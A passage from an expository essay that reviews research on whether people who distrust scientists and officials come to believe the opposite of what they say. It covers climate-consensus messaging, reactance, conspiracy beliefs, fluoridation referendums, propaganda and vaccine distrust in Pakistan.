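|---|---|---|
| 50% to 75% | 37% | 42% |
| 75% to 90% | 42% | 42% |
| 90% to 97% | 46% | 49% |
| 97% to 99% | 49% | 54% |

Shorter steps have smaller true rises, which noise hides more easily. Between 97% and 99%, the true rise would be only half a point, so nearly half of people would report a drop by chance. The 13 points is an assumption chosen to match the result for the whole range, so only the single steps test it, and for those the calculation is never more than five points off. But the calculation also assumes that nobody gave the same answer twice in a row. If many people did, chance would explain fewer of the drops.

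Noise probably does not explain everything. With 847 people, a share of about half has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so an excess of five points at the last step is unlikely to be luck. The 26% also comes from a statistical model that removes some of the noise by pulling each person's result towards the average. A minority therefore seems to believe less when more scientists agree.

Some of that minority may distrust near-unanimous agreement, as Ruth did when 99 of 100 toxicologists agreed, without thinking that scientists are usually wrong. People who think climate science has many open questions would expect honest scientists to disagree more than they do, so they may find 99% agreement suspicious. Orchinik and colleagues asked people for their belief before showing them any level of agreement. But the 26% and the 54% compare one level of agreement with another, so neither figure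 shows that anyone ended up believing less than they did at the start.

A better way to count reversers with this design would be to find people whose belief falls steadily as the stated level of agreement rises from 50% and ends below their original answer. These people would then be tested again. Agreement is also only an indirect sign that experts are right, and the record of climate scientists' past projections is a more direct one.

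### Learning about the scientists from their agreement

As agreement rose from 50% to 99%, the average rating of scientists who accept climate change also rose, by about 7 points for skill and about 5 points for bias. Both changes are reasonable, because we would expect agreement in a field of skilled and honest people and also in a field of people committed to the same conclusion.

People who came to see the scientists as more skilled at a given step tended to raise their belief in climate change, and those who came to see them as less skilled tended to lower it. Age, income, education, party and prior trust in university scientists did not reliably predict who would lower their belief. If low trust made people believe the opposite of what climate scientists say, prior trust should have predicted who lowered their belief. However, the trust question was about university scientists in general,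 and people may see climate scientists differently.

Orchinik and colleagues also tested whether better information about scientists would make their agreement more persuasive. Before answering the five questions, 837 people read a paragraph about the long history and foundations of climate science, and 861 read about how scientific institutions limit bias.

The history paragraph raised belief in human-caused climate change by an average of 2.4 points (95% interval 0.4 to 4.4), about as much as ten extra points of agreement among scientists would add. People who read it rated the skill of scientists who accept climate change 2.1 points higher and the skill of dissenting scientists lower by about as much. The paragraph about institutions raised the rated skill of scientists who accept climate change by 1.9 points, but its effect on belief in climate change was too uncertain to distinguish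 from zero.

Neither paragraph had much effect on perceived bias, which is surprising because the one about institutions addressed bias directly. A few sentences may be enough to convince people that a field is old and competent, but not that its members are impartial. Assurances about institutions may therefore not help much with people who doubt scientists' motives. More evidence of skill would not persuade people who think the scientists are lying either, because skill makes liars more effective.

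### The larger body of experiments

*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 43 experiments, 33 of them on climate change. A single message that scientists agree raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations and their own belief in the scientific facts by 0.12. The effect on belief is small. The average person who read the message believed the facts more firmly than about 55% of those who did not.

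The 43 experiments include those of Cook and Lewandowsky. Effects on people's own beliefs varied little between experiments. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues estimated that a new experiment would probably find an effect between 0.04 and 0.20, so a backlash across a whole sample is unlikely. Effects were no weaker in samples with more conservatives, but most samples had a similar political mix, so this comparison could easily have missed a difference.

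*Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) combined 20 American experiments with 19,200 participants and compared political groups within experiments. It measured the effect of consensus messages on climate attitudes, from belief in warming to support for policy. The overall effect was 0.09 standard deviations.

| Political group | Average effect | 95% interval for the average | Range expected in a new experiment |
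|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 0.06 | −0.003 to 0.13 | −0.06 to 0.19 |
| Moderates | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.14 | −0.04 to 0.20 |
| Liberals | 0.11 | 0.06 to 0.16 | −0.01 to 0.23 |

The average effect on conservatives was small, and the data narrowly fail to rule out zero. But conservatives moved in the same direction as liberals, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Conservatives also responded to other kinds of climate message, with an effect of about 0.08, so they do not seem to resist news of scientific agreement in particular. Going by the last column, an occasional experiment could show a slight backlash, but a drop as large as 0.1 would be unusual. Rode and colleagues warn that 20 experiments give limited power to detect differences between groups, and that an average can hide circumstances in which the message does harm. The conservatives in these experiments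 are also a much broader group than the strongest supporters of free markets.

Most of this evidence comes from the United States. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, ran the same experiment with 10,527 people on six continents. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A second group read this and also that 88% agree it is a crisis. The third, a control group, read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing your teeth twice a day.

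Compared with the dentists' message, the 97% message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations. It raised their belief that climate change is real by 0.06 and their belief that humans cause it by 0.10. The effects on belief did not differ detectably between countries. Adding that 88% of scientists see a crisis did not further change people's beliefs or worry. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that 88% may not be high enough to convince people. If so, a noticeable minority of dissenters weakened the message, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people were suspicious of too much agreement among scientists.

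Fewer people quit straight after reading the 97% message (267) than after reading about dentists (368), which is evidence against a backlash hidden by resentful people quitting before they answered. The sample is a larger weakness. The researchers recruited mostly through social media and mailing lists, and 68% of participants had a university degree, so the sample probably included few people who are deeply hostile to scientists.

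The results vary. Orchinik and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in about 60 countries by Madalina Vlasceanu and others, in which a consensus message worked among liberals but not among other groups. The other groups discounted or ignored the message but did not reverse it. In *The gateway (mis)belief model*, a more recent study, people saw misinformation about climate change, which lowered both their estimates of how many scientists agree and their own climate beliefs. If most people reversed what scientists say, thinking that fewer scientists agree should have strengthened their belief in climate change.

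### Whether low trust weakens or reverses the effect

Većkalov and colleagues found that people with low trust in climate scientists raised their estimates of scientific agreement more in response to the message than people with high trust did, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Right-leaning people also raised theirs slightly more than left-leaning people. Distrustful people probably raised theirs more because they had started with lower estimates and so had more to correct.

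This is good evidence that distrustful people believe the figure of 97%, but weaker evidence that they believe what scientists say about the climate. The researchers tested whether trust changed the message's effect on perceived agreement, not its effect on people's own beliefs. Someone can accept that 97% of scientists agree and attribute the agreement to a conspiracy. Something like this happened among the Americans in Cook and Lewandowsky's study. The message raised their estimates of agreement at every level of support for free markets, but it lowered acceptance of human-caused warming among the strongest supporters.

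One result suggests that people with low trust in experts still move towards what experts say. Belief that climate change is happening rose more among people who had started with low estimates of scientific agreement, and those people tended to trust climate scientists less. However, the correlation between trust and initial estimates was weak (0.20), and there was no clear sign of the same pattern for belief that humans are the cause.

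There is little evidence about how low trust affects what people themselves believe when they are told that scientists agree. In the United States, free-market supporters moved away from the scientists' view, but only at the extreme of a small sample. Among Orchinik and colleagues' participants, trust in university scientists did not predict the direction in which people's beliefs moved. Merkley's finding about mistrustful Americans may also come from fitting a straight line to the data. None of these researchers recruited a large group of people who strongly distrust climate scientists, told some of them that scientists agree, and measured what they themselves then believed.

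### The dispute over reactance

Researchers also dispute whether the message annoys people. Ma, Dixon and Hmielowski (2019) measured reactance, or resistance to feeling pressured, after Americans read that climate scientists agree. The message did not raise reactance overall, but it did among people who doubted climate change, particularly Republicans. Ma and colleagues also reported that, by raising reactance, the message reduced support for climate policy among Republican and independent doubters.

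That last result is an indirect effect, so it does not show whether the message lowered support overall. Suppose a message lowers support for a policy by 2 points by irritating people and raises it by 3 points by informing them. The indirect effect through irritation is negative, but support still rises by 1 point overall. Rode and colleagues point out that Ma and colleagues did not report the total effect on support. People who already oppose climate policy may also be more likely to say that a message annoyed them, which would link annoyance to opposition even if neither caused the other.

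Sander van der Linden, Edward Maibach and Anthony Leiserowitz replied in *Exposure to Scientific Consensus Does Not Cause Psychological Reactance* (2019). They tried to repeat the finding in a large national sample and concluded that the message does not cause reactance. But according to Rode and colleagues, conservatives in the study thought the message was more manipulative than liberals did.

Chinn and Hart (2023; online 2021), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages Cause Reactance*, tried to settle the dispute by using both sides' procedures and measures. They found that the message did cause reactance, mostly among Republicans and people who do not believe in human-caused climate change, and warned that it might backfire with these groups. But part of the difference between the groups they compared may arise because the comparison group saw no message to react against.

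Van der Linden, Cook and colleagues (2021) replied in *Do Climate Change Consensus Messages Cause Reactance?* that the extra reactance among Republicans was small and matters only if it changes what people end up believing about the climate. Several researchers in this debate have a stake in the answer. Cook led the study behind the 97% figure, and van der Linden developed a leading theory of why consensus messages work and co-authored the 27-country experiment.

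Both sides can be largely right, because the experiments that Rode and colleagues pooled suggest that some conservatives dislike the message but conservatives as a group still move slightly towards the scientists' view. Even where reactance occurs, it is not evidence that people come to believe the opposite of what scientists say.

### From belief to policy and behaviour

According to van der Linden's gateway belief model, learning that scientists agree first changes people's estimate of that agreement, then their own beliefs and worry about the climate, and finally their support for action. Van der Linden (2021) cites a meta-analysis of 30 studies in which perceived agreement was the third-strongest psychological predictor of belief in climate change. People who perceive more agreement also tend to be more supportive of climate policy. These are correlations, though, and people who support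 climate policy may pay more attention to what climate scientists think.

In the 27-country experiment, the effect of the message shrank at each stage. It moved estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, belief in human causes by 0.10, worry by 0.05, and the view that society should do more about climate change by 0.02, which was indistinguishable from zero.

Većkalov and colleagues could still have missed a small effect on support. If a message raises belief by 0.10 standard deviations, and support rises half as much as belief, support would go up by 0.05 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and Većkalov and colleagues had about 3,500. Their estimate of 0.02 has a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.08, which includes 0.05. The question was also very general, and people might answer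 differently about a particular tax or regulation.

Direct evidence on behaviour is scarce. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues, 2023) included a task in which participants' choices had real environmental consequences. The 6,816 participants saw up to 20 genuine tweets with misleading claims about climate science and policy. Beforehand, some read that almost all climate scientists agree, and others read reasons to trust the scientists of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

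The tweets reduced environmentally friendly choices in the task by 0.24 standard deviations and belief in climate change by 0.16. Neither the message about agreement nor the one about trustworthiness appreciably protected people against these effects. Spampatti and colleagues tested whether the messages could defend people against disinformation, so the result does not show what news of scientific agreement does on its own. But people also see misleading claims about the climate outside the laboratory, and one short paragraph apparently cannot offset 20 misleading tweets.

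People can also accept the science and oppose climate policy for other reasons. Cook cites research that traces conservatives' doubts about climate change partly to their dislike of the proposed remedies, because people who favour free markets dislike regulation of polluting industries. Others may believe the scientists but distrust the politicians who would spend the revenue from a carbon tax. Spampatti and colleagues cite several studies in which people who distrusted the political actors involved opposed measures such as carbon taxes. Among these people, belief in climate change was also less closely tied to support for such measures. A vote against a carbon tax is therefore poor evidence that the voter doubts what climate scientists say, let alone believes the opposite.

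## Whether people who distrust experts reject everything they say

Most people who say they distrust science accept nearly all the uncontroversial science that researchers show them, and their doubts are concentrated on a few subjects. If they generally believed the opposite of what scientists say, they would do so on dull subjects as well as on vaccines and climate change. For example, someone who didn't know whether electrons are smaller than atoms would become less inclined to believe it after learning that scientists say they are, whereas someone who ignored scientists would stay unsure.

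### Facts that nobody argues about

In *Quasi-universal acceptance of basic science in the United States*, Pfänder, Kerzreho and Mercier (2025) asked 782 Americans ten questions each about scientific facts, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses and whether diamonds are made of carbon. After each question, the researchers told participants the answer scientists agree on and asked whether they accepted it. For two of the four studies, the researchers recruited only people who opposed COVID-19 vaccines, had not received one and doubted that childhood vaccines are safe.

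Participants got 66% of the questions right on their own, and accepted 95% of the scientists' answers:

| Participants | Approximate number | Share of scientists' answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 782 | 95.1% |
| Do not trust science at all | 33 | 87.3% |
| Certain that climate change is a hoax by corrupt scientists | 89 | 91.7% |
| Certain that the Earth is flat and scientists have covered this up | 29 | 87.2% |

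People can accept an answer they already believed without trusting scientists, so the best evidence comes from the questions they got wrong. When participants in the first study got a question wrong, they switched to the scientists' answer 76% of the time. In the other three studies, they did so 90% to 96% of the time. The fourth study used only vaccine sceptics and asked about recent discoveries, such as the electric charge of the Higgs boson. They got 36% of the questions right, barely more than guessing among three options would give, but accepted 91% of the scientists' answers. If they had ignored the scientists, they would have accepted about 36%, and if they had believed the opposite of what scientists said, even fewer.

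These switching rates are for whole samples, not for the 33 people who did not trust science at all. Suppose those 33 knew as much as the average participant and accepted the scientists' answer to every question they had got right. To reach 87% acceptance overall, they must also have accepted about 63% of the scientists' answers to questions they had got wrong. If they knew less than average, they must have switched even more often.

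However, participants lost nothing by accepting an answer, and in three of the studies the researchers asked anyone who rejected one to explain why, which gave participants a reason to click "accept". The samples were also not representative of Americans. The figures probably overstate how firmly people believed what they accepted, but people who generally believed the opposite of what scientists say seem unlikely to have produced them.

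About 47% of the vaccine sceptics said they mostly agreed with the scientific answers because they had checked them independently, and about 39% said it was because they trusted scientists. But in the fourth study, participants opened an average of only 1.4 of the 20 links to sources, and those who said they had checked did not open detectably more. Some people evidently follow experts while thinking they have reached their views independently.

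People can accept dull facts from experts and still believe the opposite of what experts say on a particular subject. Ruth might think that toxicologists have a reason to lie about a preservative but not about table salt, so her likelihood ratio could be below 1 for the preservative and well above 1 for salt. Similarly, Latin Americans who distrusted experts ignored them on exercise but agreed less with advice to avoid gatherings when experts gave it.

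### Doubting climate change, vaccines or both

If general distrust made people reject whatever scientists say, those who doubt one prominent scientific claim should usually doubt others. Clulow and Reiner (2024), in *How to distinguish climate sceptics, antivaxxers, and persistent sceptics*, tested this with surveys in February 2021 of about 2,000 adults in each of eight countries: Australia, Brazil, China, India, Japan, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents counted as climate sceptics if they said climate change was no threat to their country, and as vaccine sceptics if they said they would definitely refuse a COVID-19 vaccine.

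| Group | People | Share of the 14,956 analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical of neither | 13,141 | 87.9% |
| Climate change only | 796 | 5.3% |
| COVID-19 vaccines only | 816 | 5.5% |
| Both | 203 | 1.4% |

About four in five climate sceptics did not doubt vaccines, and a similar share of vaccine sceptics did not doubt climate change. The two doubts were still linked, since 203 people held both, three times the 68 or so expected if they were unrelated. Clulow and Reiner estimated that even among people who did not trust scientists at all, doubting only climate change was about five times as common as doubting both, and doubting only vaccines was about four times as common.

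Anyone who strongly believed the opposite of whatever scientists say would probably be among the 203, so such people are rare in these samples. Some of the 203 may not be such people, because neither question was directly about what scientists say. Someone might refuse a new vaccine because they have already had the disease, or accept that the planet is warming but think their own country will cope.

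On average, people who doubted both were further to the right than those who doubted one, and they trusted scientists, their government and television news less. Clulow and Reiner argue that this small group is sceptical in general, whereas other sceptics have a narrower distrust of scientists. The evidence for this contrast is mixed. In their main analysis, distrust of scientists had a much smaller effect on the chance of doubting both than of doubting either one alone. But so few people doubt both that the chance could hardly change by as many percentage points. When they took account of trust in government and television, distrust of scientists was more strongly linked to doubting both than to doubting only one. It is clearer that people who doubt both also distrust much besides scientists.

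### Choosing an alternative to the official account

Distrust of an official account does not determine what people believe instead. Suppose that before scientists speak, Ruth thinks there is a 60% chance that humans are warming the planet, a 30% chance that the warming is natural and a 10% chance that there is no warming. She also thinks scientists are four times as likely to blame humans if humans are not responsible as if they are. When scientists do blame humans, the three probabilities should become 27%, 55% and 18%. Both alternatives become more likely by the same factor, so she now finds natural warming the most likely of the three because she already thought it more likely than no warming.

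According to a well-known claim, people who distrust officials are less discriminating than this and believe several conflicting alternatives at once. Wood, Douglas and Sutton (2012, *Dead and Alive*) asked British students about conspiracy theories, which attribute events to secret plots by powerful people. Among 137 psychology students, those who believed more strongly that Princess Diana faked her own death also believed more strongly that business enemies of her companion's family had killed her (a correlation of 0.25). Among 102 other students, those who believed more strongly that Osama bin Laden was dead before the American raid in 2011 also believed more strongly that he was still alive (0.21).

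The bin Laden correlation disappeared once the researchers accounted for how strongly students thought the US government was hiding something. Wood and colleagues concluded that people who suspect a cover-up find almost any theory more plausible if it opposes the official one. But the same students mostly accepted the official account, even though they also tended to think the government was hiding something. On average, they rated the claim that the raid killed bin Laden 5.0 out of 6 and the claim that the government was hiding something 4.7.

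Van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, pointed out that people who believe neither theory can also produce a positive correlation. Suppose 90 out of 100 people strongly disagree with both theories and score each 1 out of 5. Another five score the first theory 4 and the second 2, and the last five do the reverse. Nobody agrees with both, yet the correlation is 0.57, because the 90 score low on both.

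To test this, van Prooijen and colleagues asked 7,641 people in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States whether they believed the official account of various events, as well as two rival conspiracy theories about each. Across everyone, the correlation between rival theories was 0.40. Among people who rejected the official account it was −0.13, and −0.25 when the theories disagreed about whether someone was dead or alive. Those who rejected an official account usually preferred one alternative:

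| Official account rejected | Preferred alternative, agreement out of 5 | Other alternative, agreement out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change (61 Britons) | It is real but humans do not cause it, 4.0 | It does not exist, 2.6 |
| COVID-19 (223 Britons) | The virus is a bioweapon, 3.8 | The virus does not exist, 1.8 |
| Diana's death (224 Britons) | The government killed her, 3.7 | She faked her death, 1.3 |
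| Hitler's suicide (139 Britons) | The Russians killed him, 3.3 | He escaped to Argentina, 2.8 |
| Hitler's suicide (173 Dutch people) | He escaped to Argentina, 3.4 | The Russians killed him, 2.3 |

People who rejected the official account of climate change mostly still accepted that the climate is changing. The British and Dutch groups both rejected the official account of Hitler's death but preferred different alternatives, so something other than distrust must have determined which one each group preferred. They may have preferred the version they had heard more often, since repetition makes claims seem more accurate. Politics may also matter. *Denialist vs. warmist climate change conspiracy beliefs* distinguishes theories that deny global warming from those that accuse the powerful of hiding how bad it is, and people who distrust official statements about the climate could believe either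 kind.

Some people agree with theories that contradict each other, but often they only mean that either could be true. In *How (Ir)rational Is it to Believe in Contradictory Conspiracy Theories?*, Lukić, Žeželj and Stanković (2019) surveyed 252 Serbian students. The questionnaire had no "unsure" option, and 48% agreed with at least one pair of incompatible theories. Most of these pairs were about where someone had deliberately created HIV. Only 2% agreed both that the former president Slobodan Milošević was murdered in The Hague and that he faked his death there.

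The researchers then interviewed 26 of the students who had agreed with a conflicting pair. Some said the details were unimportant, such as whether HIV came from an American or a European laboratory if someone had made it on purpose. Others were weighing up possibilities, such as that a man was either murdered or still alive. In *Do COVID-19 Conspiracy Theory Beliefs Form a Monological Belief System?* (Miller, 2020), 34% of respondents thought it probably or definitely true both that China released the coronavirus deliberately as a weapon and that it released the virus by accident. The same reasoning may explain this result, since both theories blame China.

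The dispute continues. Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky (2026), in *Still very much dead and alive*, reanalysed data from 8,590 people, including van Prooijen's participants. They treated each rating as a probability, so 4 out of 5 became 75%, and called a pair of ratings incoherent if the probabilities for two incompatible theories added up to more than 100%. On average, 28% of people who rejected an official account were incoherent about it, compared with 9% of those who accepted it. This method is strict, since someone who agrees with one theory and chooses the midpoint for the other totals 125% and counts as incoherent, even if they chose the midpoint to mean "no idea".

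Their new experiment avoids this problem by asking 469 Americans directly for probabilities. The participants read about invented events, such as a girl who disappears from ski school and returns three days later. People who were more inclined to see conspiracies were more likely to give two incompatible plots probabilities that added up to more than 100%, but this was not true for two incompatible accidents. So these people overrate plots. But no official explains anything in the ski-school story, so a participant who suspects a plot is not believing the opposite of what an expert said.

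### Confidence in one's own knowledge

People can also reject a scientific consensus without distrusting scientists, if they are too sure of their own opinions. Suppose Ruth is 95% sure that the preservative is dangerous, and thinks the toxicologists are right nine times in ten. If they call it safe, her belief that it is safe should rise from 5% to 32%. She would still think it is probably dangerous, even after giving their statement its full weight.

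Light, Fernbach and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Overconfidence is Associated with Anti-Consensus Views on Controversial Scientific Issues*, found this kind of overconfidence among people who reject scientific consensus. They studied seven issues on which scientists largely agree, and attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and measures such as masks. The people most opposed to the consensus knew the least but thought they knew the most. Light suggests that overconfidence gets in the way of learning, according to Portland State University's *Overconfidence bolsters anti-scientific views, new PSU study finds*.

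This could explain why the vaccine sceptics in Pfänder's studies accepted so much other science. Few people have a firm opinion about the charge of the Higgs boson, so they readily accept the scientists' answer, whereas many people feel that they know about vaccines. The same overconfidence led people to choose the wrong adviser in the experiment on identifying the expert.

By contrast, *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* found that people who thought they knew more were more likely to agree with scientists that genetically modified food is safe and that humans are warming the planet. Both results could be right if confidence is high among strong supporters of the scientific view as well as among its strongest opponents. Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023), in *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in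 their understanding*, report unjustified confidence among people with more extreme attitudes to science.

These findings are correlations, so distrust might cause the overconfidence rather than result from it. Someone who stops listening to doctors and reads about vaccines elsewhere may come to feel well informed. Overconfidence also cannot explain a true reversal, because Ruth's prior belief affects how much the toxicologists change her mind but not in which direction.

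### Whether distrust comes first

Pfänder and colleagues favour the explanation that people who accept most science but reject a few findings may distrust scientists because of those findings. They suggest that someone who rejects vaccines, for example, may tell a survey that he distrusts science in general. In their data, trust in science had a strong negative correlation with belief in conspiracy theories (−0.64) but only a weak positive one with accepting basic facts (0.16 to 0.30). However, nearly everyone accepted nearly all the facts, and correlations tend to be weak when answers vary so little.

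Lowering one's trust in this way can be rational. Suppose Ruth is 95% sure that the preservative is dangerous. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the panel is competent, meaning it is right nine times in ten, and a 20% chance that it is guessing. She would then expect a competent panel to call the preservative safe only 14% of the time, and a guessing panel to do so half the time. When she hears "safe", her confidence that the panel is competent should fall from 80% to 53%. If she is wrong about the preservative, her own mistake will have made her trust a good panel less.

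The experiments described earlier suggest that trust in experts and people's beliefs can each affect the other. Americans trusted a doctor less after learning that the doctor disagreed with them about abortion. The paragraph about the history of climate science raised both people's opinion of the scientists' skill and their belief in human-caused climate change.

Some people may avoid a conflict with scientists' opinions by assuming that scientists share their own. In *The (im-)moral scientist?*, the more people agreed with a statement about climate change, vaccines, genetically modified food or evolution, the more they thought scientists agreed with it. If opinion shapes trust, people who agree with scientists should rate them as more competent. Those who accepted human-caused climate change did, but those who thought genetically modified food was safe rated scientists as less competent.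 The sample was only about 125 people. The researchers measured opinions and ratings in the same survey, so the results cannot show which came first.

People could hardly have had opinions about COVID-19 before it existed, but Priniski and Holyoak (2022) conclude in *A darkening spring* that existing distrust shaped early scepticism about the virus. They surveyed Americans on 13 March 2020, before the first wave of cases. Among the 628 people they analysed, those who distrusted Democratic politicians or feared a future COVID-19 vaccine took the virus less seriously. Once the researchers accounted for such beliefs, people's political position had no separate effect.

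But they measured distrust and scepticism in the same survey, and some of the questions nearly overlap. One statement measuring distrust of politicians was that some of them were making a big deal of COVID-19 for political gain. Anyone who already thought the virus was mild would be inclined to agree. The later surveys, in April and May, used new samples, so they cannot show whether people who were distrustful in March became more sceptical.

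Researchers can get closer to an answer by questioning the same people repeatedly. According to Miani and colleagues, such studies have found influence in both directions: people with a general tendency to see conspiracies are more likely to adopt particular theories later, and people who adopt a particular theory tend to become more conspiratorial in general. These studies are about conspiracy beliefs, not trust in scientists, and a new political loyalty or group of friends could produce both changes. But if trust in scientists works the same way, some of the distrust among people who reject a scientific finding results from rejecting it, and restoring their trust would change fewer minds than the correlation suggests.

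## Populations that distrust their government or health authorities

Votes, vaccinations and prescriptions show what distrustful people do, beyond what they say in surveys, but not necessarily why. A person may refuse an official's advice because she ignores it, believes the opposite or follows someone else. In most cases studied, distrustful people either gave the authority less weight or followed someone they trusted more. The clearest cases of people moving in the opposite direction from a message come from political propaganda, which is meant to make people take a side rather than believe a fact.

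### Votes against fluoridation

In the 1950s and 1960s, many American towns voted on whether to add fluoride to their drinking water. Health authorities recommended it as a safe way to prevent tooth decay, but voters often rejected it. *The Politics of Fluoridation in Seven California Cities* counts 11 California communities that had voted for fluoridation and more than 25 that had voted against it. Communities there had held at least 16 of these referendums since 1957, and fluoridation had won only two.

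Many sociologists blamed alienation for votes against fluoridation. They thought people who felt powerless voted no because scientists and officials were for it. The usual support is a 1962 study by John Horton and Wayne Thompson, but it examined two communities where voters had defeated proposals to borrow money for schools. Horton and Thompson found that people who felt powerless were more likely to vote no, but only if they also felt alienated from those who symbolised power in the community. They suggested that a referendum gives people who seldom take part in politics a chance to protest.

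People can cast this kind of protest vote against officials without changing their beliefs. Someone can vote against a school loan to annoy the mayor without thinking the school has enough classrooms, and can vote against fluoride while thinking it is probably safe. Horton and Thompson also compared voters with one another, not with voters in a similar town where officials had stayed silent, so their study cannot show how many people would have voted yes if nobody in authority had asked them to.

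Political scientist Harvey Sapolsky replied in the journal *Science* that voters were confused, not alienated. He pointed out that test polls often found a strong majority for fluoridation before the campaign began. People who opposed whatever officials wanted should have been against it from the start, although some may have learned only during the campaign which side officials were on.

A confused voter can reject fluoridation even after officials have moved her towards their view. Suppose Ruth thinks a serious health hazard would be 20 times as bad as healthier teeth would be good. She should then vote yes only if she thinks the chance of a hazard is below about 5%. Before the campaign she puts it at 2%, but she raises her estimate to 20% after a local doctor warns of poisoning. The health department then says fluoride is safe. She trusts the department moderately (a likelihood ratio of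 3), so she lowers her estimate to about 8%. She has given the department's statement limited weight, without ignoring it or believing the opposite, and she votes no even though she thinks the department is very probably right.

In later referendums in Portland, Oregon, and Wichita, Kansas, fluoridation won a larger share of the vote in precincts with more college graduates. That fits both explanations, since graduates may feel less powerless and may also find it easier to judge conflicting claims.

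### Propaganda that repelled hostile audiences

Studies of propaganda can often make better comparisons than studies of referendums, because radio and television signals reach some places and miss others for reasons unrelated to politics. In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) used differences in radio access across Germany and found that, once the Nazis were in power, radio propaganda led ordinary citizens to commit more anti-Semitic acts and denounce more Jews to the authorities. The propaganda worked best in places with a long history of anti-Semitism and had the opposite effect where anti-Semitism had historically been low.

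This is a backlash, but it is less clear why listeners reacted this way. People in a tolerant town might have taken the regime's hatred of Jews as evidence in the Jews' favour, but they might also have felt disgusted, or realised what would happen to a neighbour they denounced. Any of these reactions could have reduced the acts that were measured.

In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) compared Ukrainian settlements that had good reception of Russian analogue television with neighbouring settlements that had none. The signal spills over the border, but hills and other terrain can block it, so one settlement may receive it while the next does not. They looked at the presidential and parliamentary elections of 2014, held shortly after Russia annexed Crimea, using precinct results and a survey of people's viewing habits, attitudes and votes.

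Overall, access to Russian television increased support for politicians opposed to the new Ukrainian government. The survey suggested that it changed attitudes and did not just get sympathisers to vote. The effect was largest among people who had previously supported pro-Russian candidates. People already hostile to Russia either were unaffected or moved away from the message.

The overall effect therefore depended on who lived in the area, which had a history of voting for pro-Russian candidates. Suppose a broadcast raises support for such candidates by 10 points among sympathisers and lowers it by 3 points among opponents. Support rises by 4.8 points in a district where 60% of voters are sympathisers and falls by 0.4 points in one where 20% are, even though each group reacts the same way in both districts.

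Hostile voters who did not respond may have had a good signal but watched something else. Those who moved away from the candidates Russian television favoured could have had a sensible reason. A Ukrainian who thinks Russia wants to dominate her country learns something from seeing which candidate Russian television favours, just as Ruth learns something from a friend who always votes the other way. But this gives her no reason to believe the opposite of what the channel reports as fact.

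### Official denials in China

A government's denial of a rumour is more like an expert's statement than propaganda is, because it is a factual claim. People sometimes joke that they never believe a rumour until the government denies it. This response is rational if officials are more likely to deny a true rumour than a false one.

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 20% chance that a rumour about a chemical leak is true. If she thinks her government denies 90% of false rumours and 60% of true ones, a denial should lower her belief to 14%. But if she thinks it ignores most false rumours, denying only 10% of them and 40% of true ones, a denial should raise her belief to 50%. Officials who noticed this could exploit it, like the adaptive liars in the game with the boxes, by denying rumours they wanted people to believe.

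Chinese citizens do not seem, on average, to believe the opposite of what their government says. In *A War of (Mis)Information*, Huang (2017) ran an experiment within two surveys of Chinese internet users. Reading rumours lowered their trust in the government and their support for the regime, even when the rumours came with little evidence, and people from different backgrounds were about equally susceptible. Rebuttals reduced belief in the rumours, but they seldom restored political trust to its earlier level unless the government produced strong evidence or a widely trusted independent figure backed the denial.

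Most participants accepted the rebuttals of the rumours but still thought less of the government. If they had treated a denial as confirmation, the rebuttals would have strengthened their belief in the rumours. A researcher who measured only trust in the government would have concluded that the rebuttals had mostly failed.

In a survey experiment in China, Wang and Huang (2020), in *When “Fake News” Becomes Real*, found that participants believed a news item less after the authorities denied it. When participants learned that the item was true after all, they became less satisfied with the government and less inclined to believe a similar denial. Discounting denials is a reasonable response to a source caught in one falsehood.

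Survey experiments in authoritarian countries may make government denials look more persuasive than they are. Participants may hesitate to tell a researcher that they believe a rumour the government has just denied. Random assignment does not remove this problem, because only the people who read the denial know which answer officials would prefer.

People can show the same caution online. In *Wedging and Chilling*, Zhang and Gao (2025) compared posts from just before and just after an official rebuttal in an episode of online activism in China. After the rebuttal, people shared much less information, especially those who had been critical, but their beliefs and their understanding of the facts barely changed. Counting only posts would therefore have overstated how much the government persuaded people. According to Zhang and Gao, the rebuttal reduced sharing by dividing the critics and making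 their view look unpopular.

Heavy-handed messages can both repel and intimidate people. Huang's *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, which reports another survey experiment in China, found that crude propaganda could worsen people's opinion of the regime while making them less willing to protest against it. In the Latin American pandemic surveys, people's agreement with mask-wearing and their plans to wear masks also diverged.

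### Vaccination in Pakistan after the CIA's false campaign

People in Pakistan had a concrete reason to suspect health workers of lying. In 2011 the CIA wanted proof that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign as cover for collecting DNA from children in the compound. The health workers he hired did not know the campaign's real purpose.

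*The Guardian* revealed the scheme in July 2011, two months after US forces killed bin Laden. The Pakistani Taliban then stepped up their campaign against vaccines. They accused health workers of spying for the CIA and called polio vaccination a plot to sterilise Muslims.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, estimated the damage by comparing vaccination among children born before and after July 2011. Those born after spent their whole infancy under the new suspicion, while the parents of children born several months earlier had mostly decided about the first doses already. They then tested whether vaccination changed more between the two groups in districts where parties sympathetic to the Taliban had won more votes in 2008. They counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw the dose recorded on a vaccination card.

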